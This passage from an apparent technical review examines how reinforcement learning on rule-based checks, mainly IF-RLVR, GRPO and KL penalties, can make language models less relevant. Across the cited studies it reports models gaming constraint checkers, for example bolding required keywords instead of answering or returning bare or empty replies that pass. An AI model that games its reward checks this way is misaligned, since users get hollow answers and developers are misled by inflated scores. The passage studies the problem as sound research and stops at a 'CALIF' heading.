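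Substantive answers give each check more to penalise, and the penalties add up across checks. If each of five checks wrongly flags 1% of sentences and deducts a point per flag, a ten-sentence answer loses 0.5 points on average, while a one-sentence stock reply loses 0.05. That gap of 0.45 points would be only 0.09 with a single check. Subject matter can have the same effect even when the responses are equally long, for example when an answer has to quote a foreign phrase.

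Property checks sometimes favour responses that answer the prompt. A repetition check does so if most of the model's non-answers repeat the same text, and a language check does so if the model rambles when it changes language. A minimum length penalises one-line stock replies. Requiring the word "salt" in a reply about the sea probably makes the reply more relevant. Effects like these may help explain why some of Saleh and colleagues' dialogue models became more responsive.

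Developers could estimate before training whether relevance will initially rise or fall by sampling several responses to each prompt from the reference model and scoring them for R and for relevance. They should compute the covariance of the two scores within each prompt, then average over prompts. Pooling all the responses could give the wrong sign. Hard prompts may produce responses that are both messy and irrelevant, which could make the pooled covariance positive even if the cleaner responses to any given prompt are less relevant.

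### Drift without a trade-off

A policy can also become less relevant when answering doesn't lower its reward. If an answer and a stock reply have the same R, the exponential factor cancels, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them for any β. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves a version of this for verifiers that accept some wrong responses. On each prompt, the wrong responses remain the same share of the accepted ones. The same holds at every step of training if each update multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward.

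In real training, all prompts share the network's weights, so an update for one prompt changes the responses to others. *Wrong the Same Way* reports that this sharing can both suppress and amplify reward hacking. Random sampling adds noise, since GRPO can reinforce only the responses sampled in the group. The reward gap between answers and non-answers doesn't cause the changes from either source, but they may still lower relevance more often than they raise it, because a model that already answers nearly every question has more room to get worse than to improve.

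The trade-off and drift need different remedies. Under a trade-off, the stock reply earns more reward, so the KL penalty has to outweigh that gain. Drift earns no extra reward, so a penalty can resist it without giving up any reward. A control run that replaces the check scores with random numbers could separate the two. Any relevance lost in the control run is due to drift, and any further loss in the real run is probably due to the reward.

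The share of passing responses that are off-topic can rise across a set of prompts even if it doesn't change for any single prompt. Suppose the reference model passes the checks 90% of the time on an easy prompt, where 10% of passing responses are off-topic, and 10% of the time on a hard prompt, where half are. Over both prompts, 14% of passing responses are off-topic. If training makes the model pass every time on both prompts without changing the share for either, the overall figure rises to 30% because the hard prompt now contributes as many passing responses as the easy one.

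### How GRPO drops a term

When the reward is a weighted sum, the GRPO advantage splits into one piece per term:

A_i = Σ_k w_k · (r_k,i − mean of r_k) / std(R)

A check that every response in the group passes contributes nothing, as with the toxicity check in the first example about the sea. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a study of reward signals for language-model agents, derives the same result for a signal that saturates within a group. Simple checks can saturate because models learn to pass them almost every time. In *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which trained models to follow several constraints at once, the models met nearly all constraints on format, punctuation and length.

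Dropping a constant from R doesn't change π*, but dividing by the standard deviation then lets any term that still varies dominate the update, however small its weight. In the agent study, varying the extra reward's weight tenfold made no consistent difference in groups where every attempt had failed, and training collapsed at every weight.

The division also weakens the KL penalty, because GRPO doesn't rescale it. Maximising R/σ − β · KL, where σ is the standard deviation, gives the same policy as maximising R − βσ · KL. In the worked example, σ starts at 0.15 and can't exceed 0.25, so in a large group β = 0.5 acts like 0.125 at most. The formula gives the answer a share of 0.14 when β is 0.125, compared with 0.77 when β is 0.5.

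A relevance term can also stop affecting the update. If 1% of a policy's responses fail to answer the prompt, a group of 8 has about an 8% chance of including one, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance. In all other groups, every response passes, so a pass-or-fail relevance term contributes nothing and the update favours the answers with the fewest faults that the other checks can detect. The policy can then keep answering the prompt while its answers get thinner. A graded relevance score would still distinguish a thin answer from a full one.

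Even when the relevance term is active, adding it to the other terms before normalising can hide its effect. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO gives the same advantage to all responses with the same weighted sum, even if their scores on the individual terms differ. This happened when the remark about walks tied with two flawed answers. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into code, notes that the terms that vary most can dominate the total.

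*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward term within the group before adding the terms together. Take a group of eight in which one response doesn't answer the prompt and four repeat themselves. After separate normalisation, passing the relevance check scores 3.0 more than failing it, while passing the repetition check scores 2.0 more, so the rarer failure gets the larger penalty. With equal weights, plain GRPO would penalise both failures equally. Separate normalisation helps only if at least one term depends on the prompt, because rescaling prompt-independent checks can't create information about relevance.

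### Incentives for an agent with several tasks

Economists studied a similar problem long before anyone trained language models with reinforcement learning. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer (the principal) paying a worker (the agent) who divides effort among several tasks. The agent dislikes risk, bears a personal cost C that depends on effort, and receives a wage that is a linear function of noisy performance measures. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores in basic skills, while no one can measure how well the teacher encourages higher-order thinking.

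If the test measures basic skills without noise, the best bonus rate in their model is

α = B_1 − B_2 · C_12 / C_22

B_1 and B_2 are the marginal values to the employer of effort on basic skills and on thinking. C_12 is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C_22 is how fast the marginal cost of teaching thinking rises with effort on it. The bonus should be smaller, perhaps zero, if the tasks compete for effort (C_12 is positive), and larger if they support each other (C_12 is negative). Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a home-repair contractor whose work is worthless without some quality that the homeowner can't measure. The best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

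Parts of this model fit text generation well. A clean response that doesn't answer the question is close to worthless, much like the contractor's work. The model also assumes that people do some work without a bonus, and an instruction-tuned model similarly already answers questions before this stage of training. The assumption about effort fits badly, because a policy doesn't get tired, and writing in the right language doesn't use up attention it needs for answering.

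A version of the formula survives if the KL penalty takes the place of the agent's cost. Putting slightly more weight on R raises its average in proportion to Var(R) and changes average relevance in proportion to Cov(f, R). For a designer who counts the KL penalty as a real cost, the best weight on the checks is then

α = B_1 + B_2 · Cov(f, R) / Var(R)

where B_1 is now the value of a point of R and B_2 is the value of an answer. Negative covariance plays the part of competing tasks. In the worked example, gaining half a point of R means giving up the answer, so Cov(f, R) / Var(R) = −2 and α = B_1 − 2B_2. If a point on the checks is worth 1 and an answer is worth more than 0.5, the designer should give the checks no positive weight at all. This is the counterpart of the contractor's fixed wage, and it applies only while nothing rewards answering directly.

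Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic model to AI systems more literally. They assume that a system divides a fixed budget of effort among dimensions of quality and that its reward covers only some of them. They conclude that the system will always put too little effort into the rest, whatever the training method. They justify the budget by noting, correctly, that all computation is finite, but their proof also needs each dimension to use up part of the budget. This can be roughly true under a strict length limit, where a required disclaimer takes up space that the answer could have used, but avoiding insults doesn't use up any of the budget. They also compare the system's effort with the ideal allocation, not with the model before training, so their result doesn't imply that training will make a model's responses less relevant.

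### Omitted attributes and hackable rewards

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how bad the outcome can be when a reward omits something people care about. In its model, the world has several attributes, people want more of each one, and a resource constraint limits the total. A robot maximises a *proxy*, a stand-in for what people want that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the others. If the attributes settle at fixed values, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

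That step needs a proxy that can always go higher. Most checks on text have a maximum score. For example, a response that is entirely in English can't become more English by ignoring the question. Where answers can reach the maximum, making them less relevant doesn't raise the reward, and without a KL penalty, relevant and irrelevant responses that reach it are rewarded equally. Where answers fall short of the maximum, as in the worked example, the argument applies and relevance can fall to its minimum. A further theorem shows that people can end up arbitrarily badly off, but it requires omitted attributes that can fall far enough, and a useless reply can get only so much less relevant.

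Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem disappears if the robot has to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, because any gain on the proxy is then a real gain. The KL penalty is a much looser version of this rule. It penalizes changes in the probabilities of responses, whether or not those changes affect relevance, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the average reward under one and lowers it under the other. Their example is a robot that cleans three equally valuable rooms. A reward for cleaning two particular rooms is unhackable, because no plan that scores higher leaves fewer rooms clean. A reward for cleaning only one room is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning that room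 than by cleaning the other two, even though fewer rooms end up clean. Roughly, a designer can safely leave things out of a reward if all of them together matter less than any single thing left in.

A reward that ignores relevance easily fails this test. Suppose answering the prompt has a true value of 3 points and passing each of two checks has a true value of 1, but the reward counts only the checks. An answer that passes one check has a true value of 4 and a reward of 1. A stock reply that passes both checks without answering the prompt has a true value of 2 and a reward of 2. Switching from the answer to the stock reply therefore raises the reward and lowers the true value.

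Their more general main theorem applies when a designer allows every policy, or any set in which all the probabilities can vary a little in every direction. In that case, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies the same way or one of them is constant. The theorem also assumes finitely many situations and actions, which holds for a fixed set of prompts and a length limit. A network can't strictly vary every probability freely, because it has far fewer weights than there are possible responses. This matters little here, since two policies are enough to show that a reward is hackable.

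In the idealised setting, the theorem also applies to the policies within any fixed KL distance of the reference model. Staying close to the reference model can therefore limit the damage, but it can't make the reward unhackable. But as Skalse and colleagues stress, a hackable reward doesn't guarantee that hacking will happen. Their definition covers every possible change of policy, while the covariance condition applies only to changes along the path that the reward and the KL penalty favour. In the example with looping text, the reward is hackable from the start, yet the best policy at β = 0.5 answers more often than the reference model.

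## Evidence from training on checkable constraints

Training on constraint checks shows most clearly what happens when a reward leaves out relevance. A constraint check doesn't use the request, and it is usually simple enough to measure its property correctly, whereas a toxicity classifier can make mistakes. If a model passes more checks after training but answers worse, a faulty check is therefore an unlikely explanation. Yoon and colleagues trace IF-RLVR to Tülu 3, a 2024 open recipe for training language models, and to a 2025 paper by Pyatkin and colleagues, which supplied the benchmark and training constraints that later studies use.

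### IFEval and IFBench

IFEval, the older of the two main benchmarks, has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints from a list of 25 types. Models with only 2 billion parameters now score above 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models on those 25 types, so they built IFBench from 58 constraints that models were unlikely to have been trained on. Each of its 300 prompts combines a real user request with one or two of these constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

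Neither benchmark checks whether the response answers the request. This affects how people compare models, because the widely used evaluation platform Artificial Analysis measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint score, as Yoon and colleagues point out.

For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraint types, called IFTrain, and combined them with those from IFEval. They attached up to six constraints to ordinary instructions, left out contradictory combinations, and trained with GRPO. None of IFBench's 58 types appeared in training, so a higher IFBench score can't come from practising those constraints.

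### Better compliance, worse answers

The table shows the results for Tülu 3 8B. The starting checkpoint had already been trained with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which uses pairs of better and worse responses.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Familiar constraints | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | New constraints | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | General requests, with an LLM judge | 33.5 | 21.3 |
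| GSM8K | School mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The model kept nearly all of its knowledge and reasoning ability, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the fall on AlpacaEval 2. Pyatkin and colleagues say the training "slightly harms" such evaluations, but "slightly" seems too mild when the score fell by more than a third.

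One of their sample outputs shows how bad an individual answer can get. The user asked which price cut would maximise the daily profit of a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more for every yuan it takes off the price. The constraints required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model wrote those five words in bold, over and over. A long explanation could easily have included all the required words and the correct answer, which is a cut of 19.6 yuan for a profit of 10,404 yuan.

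Pyatkin and colleagues called this over-optimisation and suggested adding a preference reward model. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) also describes models that exploit the checks without doing what the user wanted, and proposes checking the user's intent during training.

Yoon and colleagues ran the experiment on newer models and measured both constraint satisfaction and quality on the same responses. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each with and without "thinking" (a chain of thought), plus the Tülu 3 8B checkpoint. They trained on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench across the five settings rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Response quality, graded by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in every setting, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

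The largest gains in constraint satisfaction and the largest losses in quality both came from constraints on individual words, which the original models had satisfied least often. One prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list that used "!?!?" for bullet points. Qwen3-1.7B originally defined all four terms but left out the bullets. That response failed the check and scored 5 for quality. After IF-RLVR, the model put "!?!?" in front of each of the four words but left out the definitions. This response passed the check and scored 1 for quality.

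ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 human-written instructions, helps to separate the two effects because it uses different yes-or-no questions for different requirements. Its "utility" questions cover whether an answer is useful and factual, and its "format" questions cover layout and length.

| Model | Utility before | Utility after | Format before | Format after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.09 | 40.93 | 50.70 | 50.45 |
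| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 54.86 | 50.91 | 51.47 | 55.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.31 | 52.64 | 55.59 | 55.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 63.27 | 62.60 | 57.72 | 63.07 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 58.89 | 49.99 | 51.43 | 55.35 |

Utility fell in all five settings, while format rose in four. The two thinking models lost much less utility and gained more on format than the same models without thinking. Planning before answering may help a model satisfy both the constraint and the request, but the thinking runs also used a higher learning rate and allowed longer responses, so planning may not be the reason. Across ComplexBench and two other benchmarks that grade a wider range of requirements, IF-RLVR beat the original model in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

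The two papers are not fully independent, because they share an author (Hamish Ivison), training data and judge instructions. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and Georgia Tech, provide a separate test in *QUBRIC*. As a baseline for their own method, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on checkable format constraints. The model's IFEval score rose from 84.0 to 89.4, but its score on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares responses in pairs, fell from 71.0 to 63.8 on hard prompts and from 51.6 to 42.5 on creative writing.

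The damage was again limited to some tests. The score on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversations, rose from 40.2 to 45.4, and the average on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning barely changed (56.4 to 56.7). Zhang and colleagues had little reason to tune a baseline carefully, so the size of the Arena-Hard losses may be misleading. Yoon and colleagues were also proposing an improvement on the method they found harmful. But Pyatkin and colleagues found the same pattern despite having the opposite incentive, since the model that got worse came from their own method.

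### Released models

Some released models show the same combination of higher compliance and lower quality. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of checkpoints from OLMo 3, a family of open models. Each pair had one checkpoint from after DPO and one from after the reinforcement learning that followed. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more IFBench constraints and had lower response quality.

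The OLMo 3 developers mixed constraint prompts with other tasks in that stage, so the comparison can't show how much of the decline came from the constraint checks. The five controlled runs are better evidence of the checks' effect, since the checks were their only reward and quality fell in all five.

Yoon and colleagues also tested current frontier models on IFBench, this time averaging grades from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to answer the requests less well. The models tested both with and without constraints all answered well when they saw only the request. Adding the constraints made their answers worse, and the drop was largest for the models that satisfied the most constraints. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply "No. 0 1 2 3 4", quoted earlier, scored 2.00, while its answer to the same request without the constraint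 scored 9.33.

This comparison is a correlation between models that differ in many ways, and it could arise without any training on constraint checks. Following an awkward constraint makes an answer worse, so a model that follows constraints will get a higher constraint score and a lower quality score than one that ignores them, however it learned to follow them. The comparison is good evidence that a model can score high on IFBench while giving empty answers, but it provides little evidence about why models give them.

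DeepSeek V4 Pro also does well on a benchmark that grades content. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on writing documents on set topics. Code checked requirements such as language and word counts, and an LLM judge checked whether the text covered specified content. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.87 out of 1, second to Kimi K3 at 0.90 and ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.84.

The two results for DeepSeek V4 Pro are compatible. LIFT prompts list the required content alongside the other constraints, while an IFBench prompt makes a request and then adds a constraint. A model that focuses on listed requirements could therefore do well on LIFT and badly on IFBench. Still, the LIFT score is a reason not to treat "No. 0 1 2 3 4" as typical of the model.

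### Measures that need no judge

LLM judges graded the responses in nearly all of these comparisons. The judge in the five controlled runs graded on depth and creativity as well as relevance, so it may have marked down adequate short answers. Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings that could settle this. Averaging across three judges, as they did for the frontier models, reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences but not of preferences all three share.

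The length of responses provides some evidence that doesn't depend on a judge. In the run with Qwen3-1.7B, average length fell from 485 tokens to 152. Goldstein and colleagues found a similar collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain with GRPO. They sampled 200 responses to prompts outside the training set every 10 steps:

| Training step | Median length in words | Responses under 30 words that score at least 0.8 |
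|---|---|---|
| Start | 114 | not stated |
| 180 | 28.5 | 28.5% |
| 390 | 18 | 38% |

The reward in this run was 1 if a response satisfied every constraint and 1/256 if it did not. By step 180, some high-scoring responses contained only the words or symbols that the constraints required. By step 390, Goldstein and colleagues also saw section headings with nothing under them and one phrase repeated at length. The reward had levelled off at its maximum by step 180, so shortening responses after that could have raised it very little. The later shortening looks like the drift described earlier, although an occasional failed check could still have favoured shorter responses.

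A response can become shorter without becoming less relevant. *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions in scientific work, reports that reinforcement learning with constraint checks raised a model's compliance partly by cutting introductions and remarks about the answer. Such cuts could explain a modest drop in length, but they are unlikely to reduce the median length from 114 words to 18, and they don't explain headings with no text.

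Yoon and colleagues also measured how likely each response was under the original model when it was given only the request. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-probability per token fell from −1.50 before IF-RLVR to −5.91 after it. The original model would have given a typical token about a 22% chance in the earlier responses and about 0.3% in the later ones, which were therefore very unusual replies to the request.

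This measure can also mislead. A model that hasn't seen the constraint assigns a low probability even to a good answer if the constraint is strange, and it can assign a high probability to a useless, repetitive response. The fall in probability is more informative when combined with the drop in length. Full answers in an odd style would also have lower probabilities, but they wouldn't normally use two-thirds fewer tokens.

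### Whether constraints leave room for an answer

Some constraints make a good answer impossible or nearly so. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word has to start with the next letter of the alphabet. If a model obeys, the summary will probably be poor, and the user is partly to blame. So if quality falls after training, the reason could simply be that the model has started to do what users asked.

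Several results suggest that this is not the full explanation. Pyatkin and colleagues checked IFBench by hand to avoid prompts where a model could not satisfy both the request and the constraint. This removes direct conflicts but leaves constraints that make answering harder.

Better evidence comes from the prompts on which the original model had already satisfied the constraints. Yoon and colleagues separated these from prompts on which the model passed only after training:

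| Constraint check before and after IF-RLVR | Average change in response quality |
|---|---|
| Passed both times | −1.26 |
| Failed before, passed after | −2.05 |

In the first row, the original model's answers already satisfied the constraints, and training lowered their grades without improving compliance. The single-word reply "config", described earlier, is an extreme case.

The second row is harder to interpret because it includes constraints that the original model couldn't satisfy, and some of those may lower quality however well a model is trained. The larger loss doesn't measure that effect exactly, since the two rows cover different prompts. Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, adds a bonus based on the probability of the response given the request alone. Models trained with it lost only 0.28 points on prompts that went from failing to passing, which suggests that much of the 2.05-point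 loss was avoidable. But CALIF models satisfied fewer constraints than IF-RLVR models, and the ones they learned to satisfy may have been easier to combine with a good answer.

Awkward constraints are also unlikely to explain the drops on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, because these benchmarks consist of general requests with no added IFBench-style constraints. The models had apparently carried habits from constraint training into ordinary answers. The objection about judging still applies to these scores, since they come from LLM judges, and the objection about constraints still applies to the length measurements. An alternative explanation would have to account for both sets of results and for the quality lost on constraints that the models could already satisfy.

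### Training runs with less damage

IF-RLVR does not always make answers worse. In *SciIF*, the share of responses that satisfied a single constraint rose from 5.0% to 11.7%, while the share of correct answers went from 24.3% to 25.7%. The small gain in compliance may have left less room for answers to get worse. Correctness is also a narrower measure than response quality, since a one-line answer can be correct.

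Goldstein and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by making the reward depend on content too. Their training set, LIFT-Train, uses the same kind of document-writing tasks as their benchmark, and an LLM judge checks the required content. The table compares the results of training the same Qwen2.5-7B model for 180 steps on LIFT-Train and on IFTrain.

| Benchmark | Before | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
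|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

With LIFT-Train, no high-scoring response ever fell below 30 words. Writing a document takes more text than answering a typical chat request, so Goldstein and colleagues also trained on a version without outlines, with prompts like IFTrain's. That version didn't collapse either. The topics still differed from IFTrain's, which leaves some doubt about whether the content checks prevented the collapse.

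LIFT-Train avoided the damage, but it also raised the IFBench score by less than a point, compared with 16 points for IFTrain. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a content reward would preserve relevance if constraint satisfaction rose as much as it did with IFTrain. The differences on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which grade a broader range of requirements, are only one or two points in either direction, so the change in length is much stronger evidence of harm from IFTrain.

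*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026), Amazon's report on how it trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, describes larger gains on constraints with no obvious collapse. The instruction-following stage used 14,000 single-turn prompts and 13,000 conversations. Each single-turn prompt had two to six constraints that Python code could check. Code or an LLM judge checked the requirements in the conversations, such as avoiding shellfish recipes for a user who had mentioned an allergy several turns earlier. A response earned a positive reward only if it met every requirement for its prompt.

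During this stage, IFBench rose from 63.8 to 77.8, MultiChallenge from 31.1 to 55.8 and AdvancedIF from 45.5 to 62.9. By contrast, Goldstein and colleagues saw a small loss on AdvancedIF after IFTrain. Responses became shorter, which Chang and colleagues attribute to rewarding only necessary requirements, and they saw "no serious hacking". About half the prompts still had no reward for answering the request, but the conversations may have made up for this, since the same network handled both kinds of prompt. The model was also far larger than most of those in the other experiments, had already been trained on reasoning, and trained for only 90 steps in this stage, so the mixture of prompts is only one possible explanation.

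*Rufus-Air* doesn't rule out damage to open-ended answers, because Chang and colleagues report no Arena-Hard scores from directly before and after the constraint training. Three stages later, the model scored 83.1 on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, compared with 55.0 for GLM-4.5-Air, another model built from the same base. On creative writing, it scored only 38.6, compared with 60.3 for GLM-4.5-Air. A final stage with a preference reward model raised the creative-writing score to 53.0. The earlier low score could have come from the constraint training, the three stages of tool-use training that followed it, or the model's initial fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Rufus-Air*, trained a smaller model on constraints alone, and it lost 9.1 points on the same creative-writing benchmark.

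## The view that closeness to the original model keeps answers relevant

The models in these experiments could answer requests before their constraint training began. On one view, the reward therefore doesn't have to teach relevance. Training only has to preserve this ability, and a KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, which has it. The penalty needs no stored answers, preference data or judge, and it also protects qualities that the designer never thought to list.

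This view has support for pass-or-fail checks, where the optimal policy keeps the reference model's proportions among passing responses, as shown earlier. As β approaches zero, training becomes what *Wrong the Same Way* calls a filter, which removes only the failing responses. Suppose that, under some constraint, the reference model gives a full answer that fails the check 75% of the time, a full answer that passes 20% of the time, and a bare reply that passes 5% of the time. After filtering, every response passes, and the share of full answers falls from 95% to 80%. Some relevance is lost, but far less than in the collapse to replies such as "config".

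### Early uses in music, dialogue and stories

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used a KL penalty to improve a network that wrote melodies. They trained the network to predict the next note in real tunes and froze a copy. They then rewarded the network for following rules of music theory and penalised it for diverging from the copy. These rules don't define a good tune, and they argued that hand-written rewards are often too incomplete to trust, so they needed the penalty to preserve what the rules left out.

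Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the method to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained VHRED, the dialogue model that Saleh and colleagues also used, on a fixed set of 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies. Most of the reward came from signs that users were enjoying themselves, such as positive sentiment, longer conversations and laughter. Another part rewarded the model for asking questions, which it could do whatever the user said.

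Without a KL penalty, the model asked a question every turn and filled its 30-token limit with phrases like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it answered "hey, what's up?" with "i'm not sure, but i'm glad to see you". Crowdworkers rated how related the replies were to their own messages on a 7-point scale. Two versions without the penalty scored 1.91 and 1.98, while three versions with it scored between 2.31 and 2.49. The margins of error overlap, although the difference in total score across five ratings was statistically significant. The penalty also made the reward for asking questions much safer to use. A model trained on that reward alone, with the penalty, got the second-best quality rating of eight single-reward models.

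Compared with VHRED before reinforcement learning, the penalised models drew more positive reactions from users but did not get better quality ratings. Jaques and colleagues think their rewards didn't cover everything that makes a good conversation. The penalty seems only to have maintained the original model's quality, which was low, with a relatedness score below 2.5 out of 7.

A few months later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that they "rely on the KL term", meaning this penalty, "to encourage coherence and topicality". Their model, a version of GPT-2, continued excerpts from books for 24 tokens, and people compared the continuations only on style, either positive sentiment or vivid description. After the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its continuations to the original's 88% of the time for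 sentiment and 86% for description. Because people were judging style, these figures provide little evidence about whether the text stayed on topic.

Story continuation also suits the penalty unusually well. Language models learn to predict plausible continuations, so the reference model's probabilities come close to measuring whether a continuation fits the story, which the style reward omits. The penalty suits requests with awkward constraints less well, because the reference model may rarely give a good response to them.

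Ziegler and colleagues found β an unreliable control. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. In some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and adjusted β during training:

β_next = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Here e is the relative gap between the current KL divergence and the target, clipped to the range −0.2 to 0.2. While the divergence is more than 20% above the target, β rises by 2% at each step.

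### Stopping early

Developers can also limit distance by ending training sooner. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens to the true goal as a policy moves away from its starting point. A large reward model played the part of human judges, and the researchers called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and then trained policies against the smaller ones. The gold reward first rose and then fell, following

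R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are fitted constants. The slope is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1), so that is the best distance at which to stop. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a 2026 paper on predicting such losses, notes that researchers have found a similar rise and fall in training methods with no separate reward model.

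Adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold reward at any given KL distance. It only made the gold reward level off sooner, which Gao and colleagues compare to early stopping. If this holds generally, the penalty and early stopping are two ways of choosing a point on the same curve of gold reward against KL distance. The researchers warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also point out that a short KL distance doesn't guarantee safety, because a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

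Their small reward models took the prompt as input and had learned something about good answers, which helps explain the initial rise. Checks that don't use the prompt may not produce one. If answers score lower than non-answers from the start, relevance falls from the first step, and stopping early only limits the decline.

Early stopping also weakens the claim that this approach needs no grader. The training reward can keep improving while answers get worse, so someone has to measure relevance to know when to stop. This can take little work, since it only has to cover a sample of responses from a few checkpoints, and the policy never trains against it. But there may be no good point to stop. In Goldstein and colleagues' IFTrain run, the large gain on IFBench and the collapse in length had both appeared by step 180. Stopping earlier would have kept answers longer but probably lost some of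 that gain.

### The cost of a stronger penalty

Yoon and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty could preserve response quality during constraint training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B at seven values of β, from 0 to 0.05. At β = 0.001, constraint satisfaction rose from 22.22 to 41.44 and response quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16. Larger values reduced the loss of quality. At β = 0.05, quality was still 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only to 23.00, a gain about 96% smaller than at β = 0.001.

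The penalty blocks wanted changes because it depends on how far the probabilities move, whether or not the move improves the response. For the reference model that passes a check 25% of the time, a policy that always passes has a KL divergence of at least log(1/0.25), about 1.39, even if it answers as well as the reference model's passing responses. A policy that always gives the bare reply has a higher divergence, about 3.0. The penalty therefore favours answers, but raising β to discourage bare replies also increases the penalty for following the constraint properly.

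The result at β = 0.001 is harder to explain with the filter theory. Filtering alone could lower quality if the passing responses were already worse than the failing ones. But IF-RLVR also lowered quality on prompts where the original model had passed, so filtering is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

One possible cause is that all prompts share a network. *Wrong the Same Way* tested this with a tiny model that learned single-digit multiplication on 64 prompts. For each prompt, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted responses. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, training reduced that share to 2.5%. When all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16% after training, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. At a higher learning rate, the shared wrong answer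 became much more common in all ten runs. The difference between shared and unshared wrong answers disappeared when every prompt had its own copy of the network.

A reply that only lists the required words resembles the shared wrong answer in the experiment. Such replies pass the check on many prompts, and each success can make the model more likely to reply this way on the others. The experiment used two-digit answers and a network of about 100,000 parameters, so this is only a hypothesis about language models.

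In the same experiment, a KL penalty sometimes made the model less accurate. When the reward accepted a wrong answer on only one prompt, training was removing the error on its own. Raising β to 0.3 restored the original proportion of wrong answers and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Such a penalty preserves the reference model's faults as well as its strengths, so it helps only when the original mix is better than what training would otherwise reach.

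Many developers now use a weak penalty or none. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that weakening or removing the penalty can improve performance in some domains, such as mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing it common practice and says that this "does not lead to over-optimization". Yoon and colleagues found lower response quality in OLMo 3 checkpoints, which is a reason to doubt that claim for constraint prompts, though other parts of the training could have caused the lower quality.

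Other developers keep the penalty but update the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a paper on long training runs for reasoning, describes resetting it periodically, as DeepSeek-R1's training also did. This lets the policy keep improving but weakens its connection to the original model. In the ideal case, where each round of training reaches the optimum before the next reset, n rounds have the same effect as dividing β by n. In the earlier example, the policy answered 77% of the time at β = 0.5. Five such rounds would take it to the optimum for β = 0.1, where it answered only 6% of the time.

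The same β can also have different effects depending on how the penalty is implemented. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that one natural way of adding the penalty to the training loss has no restraining effect on average, while another leads to a different policy from the intended one. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics at β = 0.1, versions with correct gradients always outperformed a common version with incorrect ones. The sweep on Qwen3-1.7B is still good evidence of a trade-off, but the trade-off might be milder with a better implementation of the penalty.

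### CALIF

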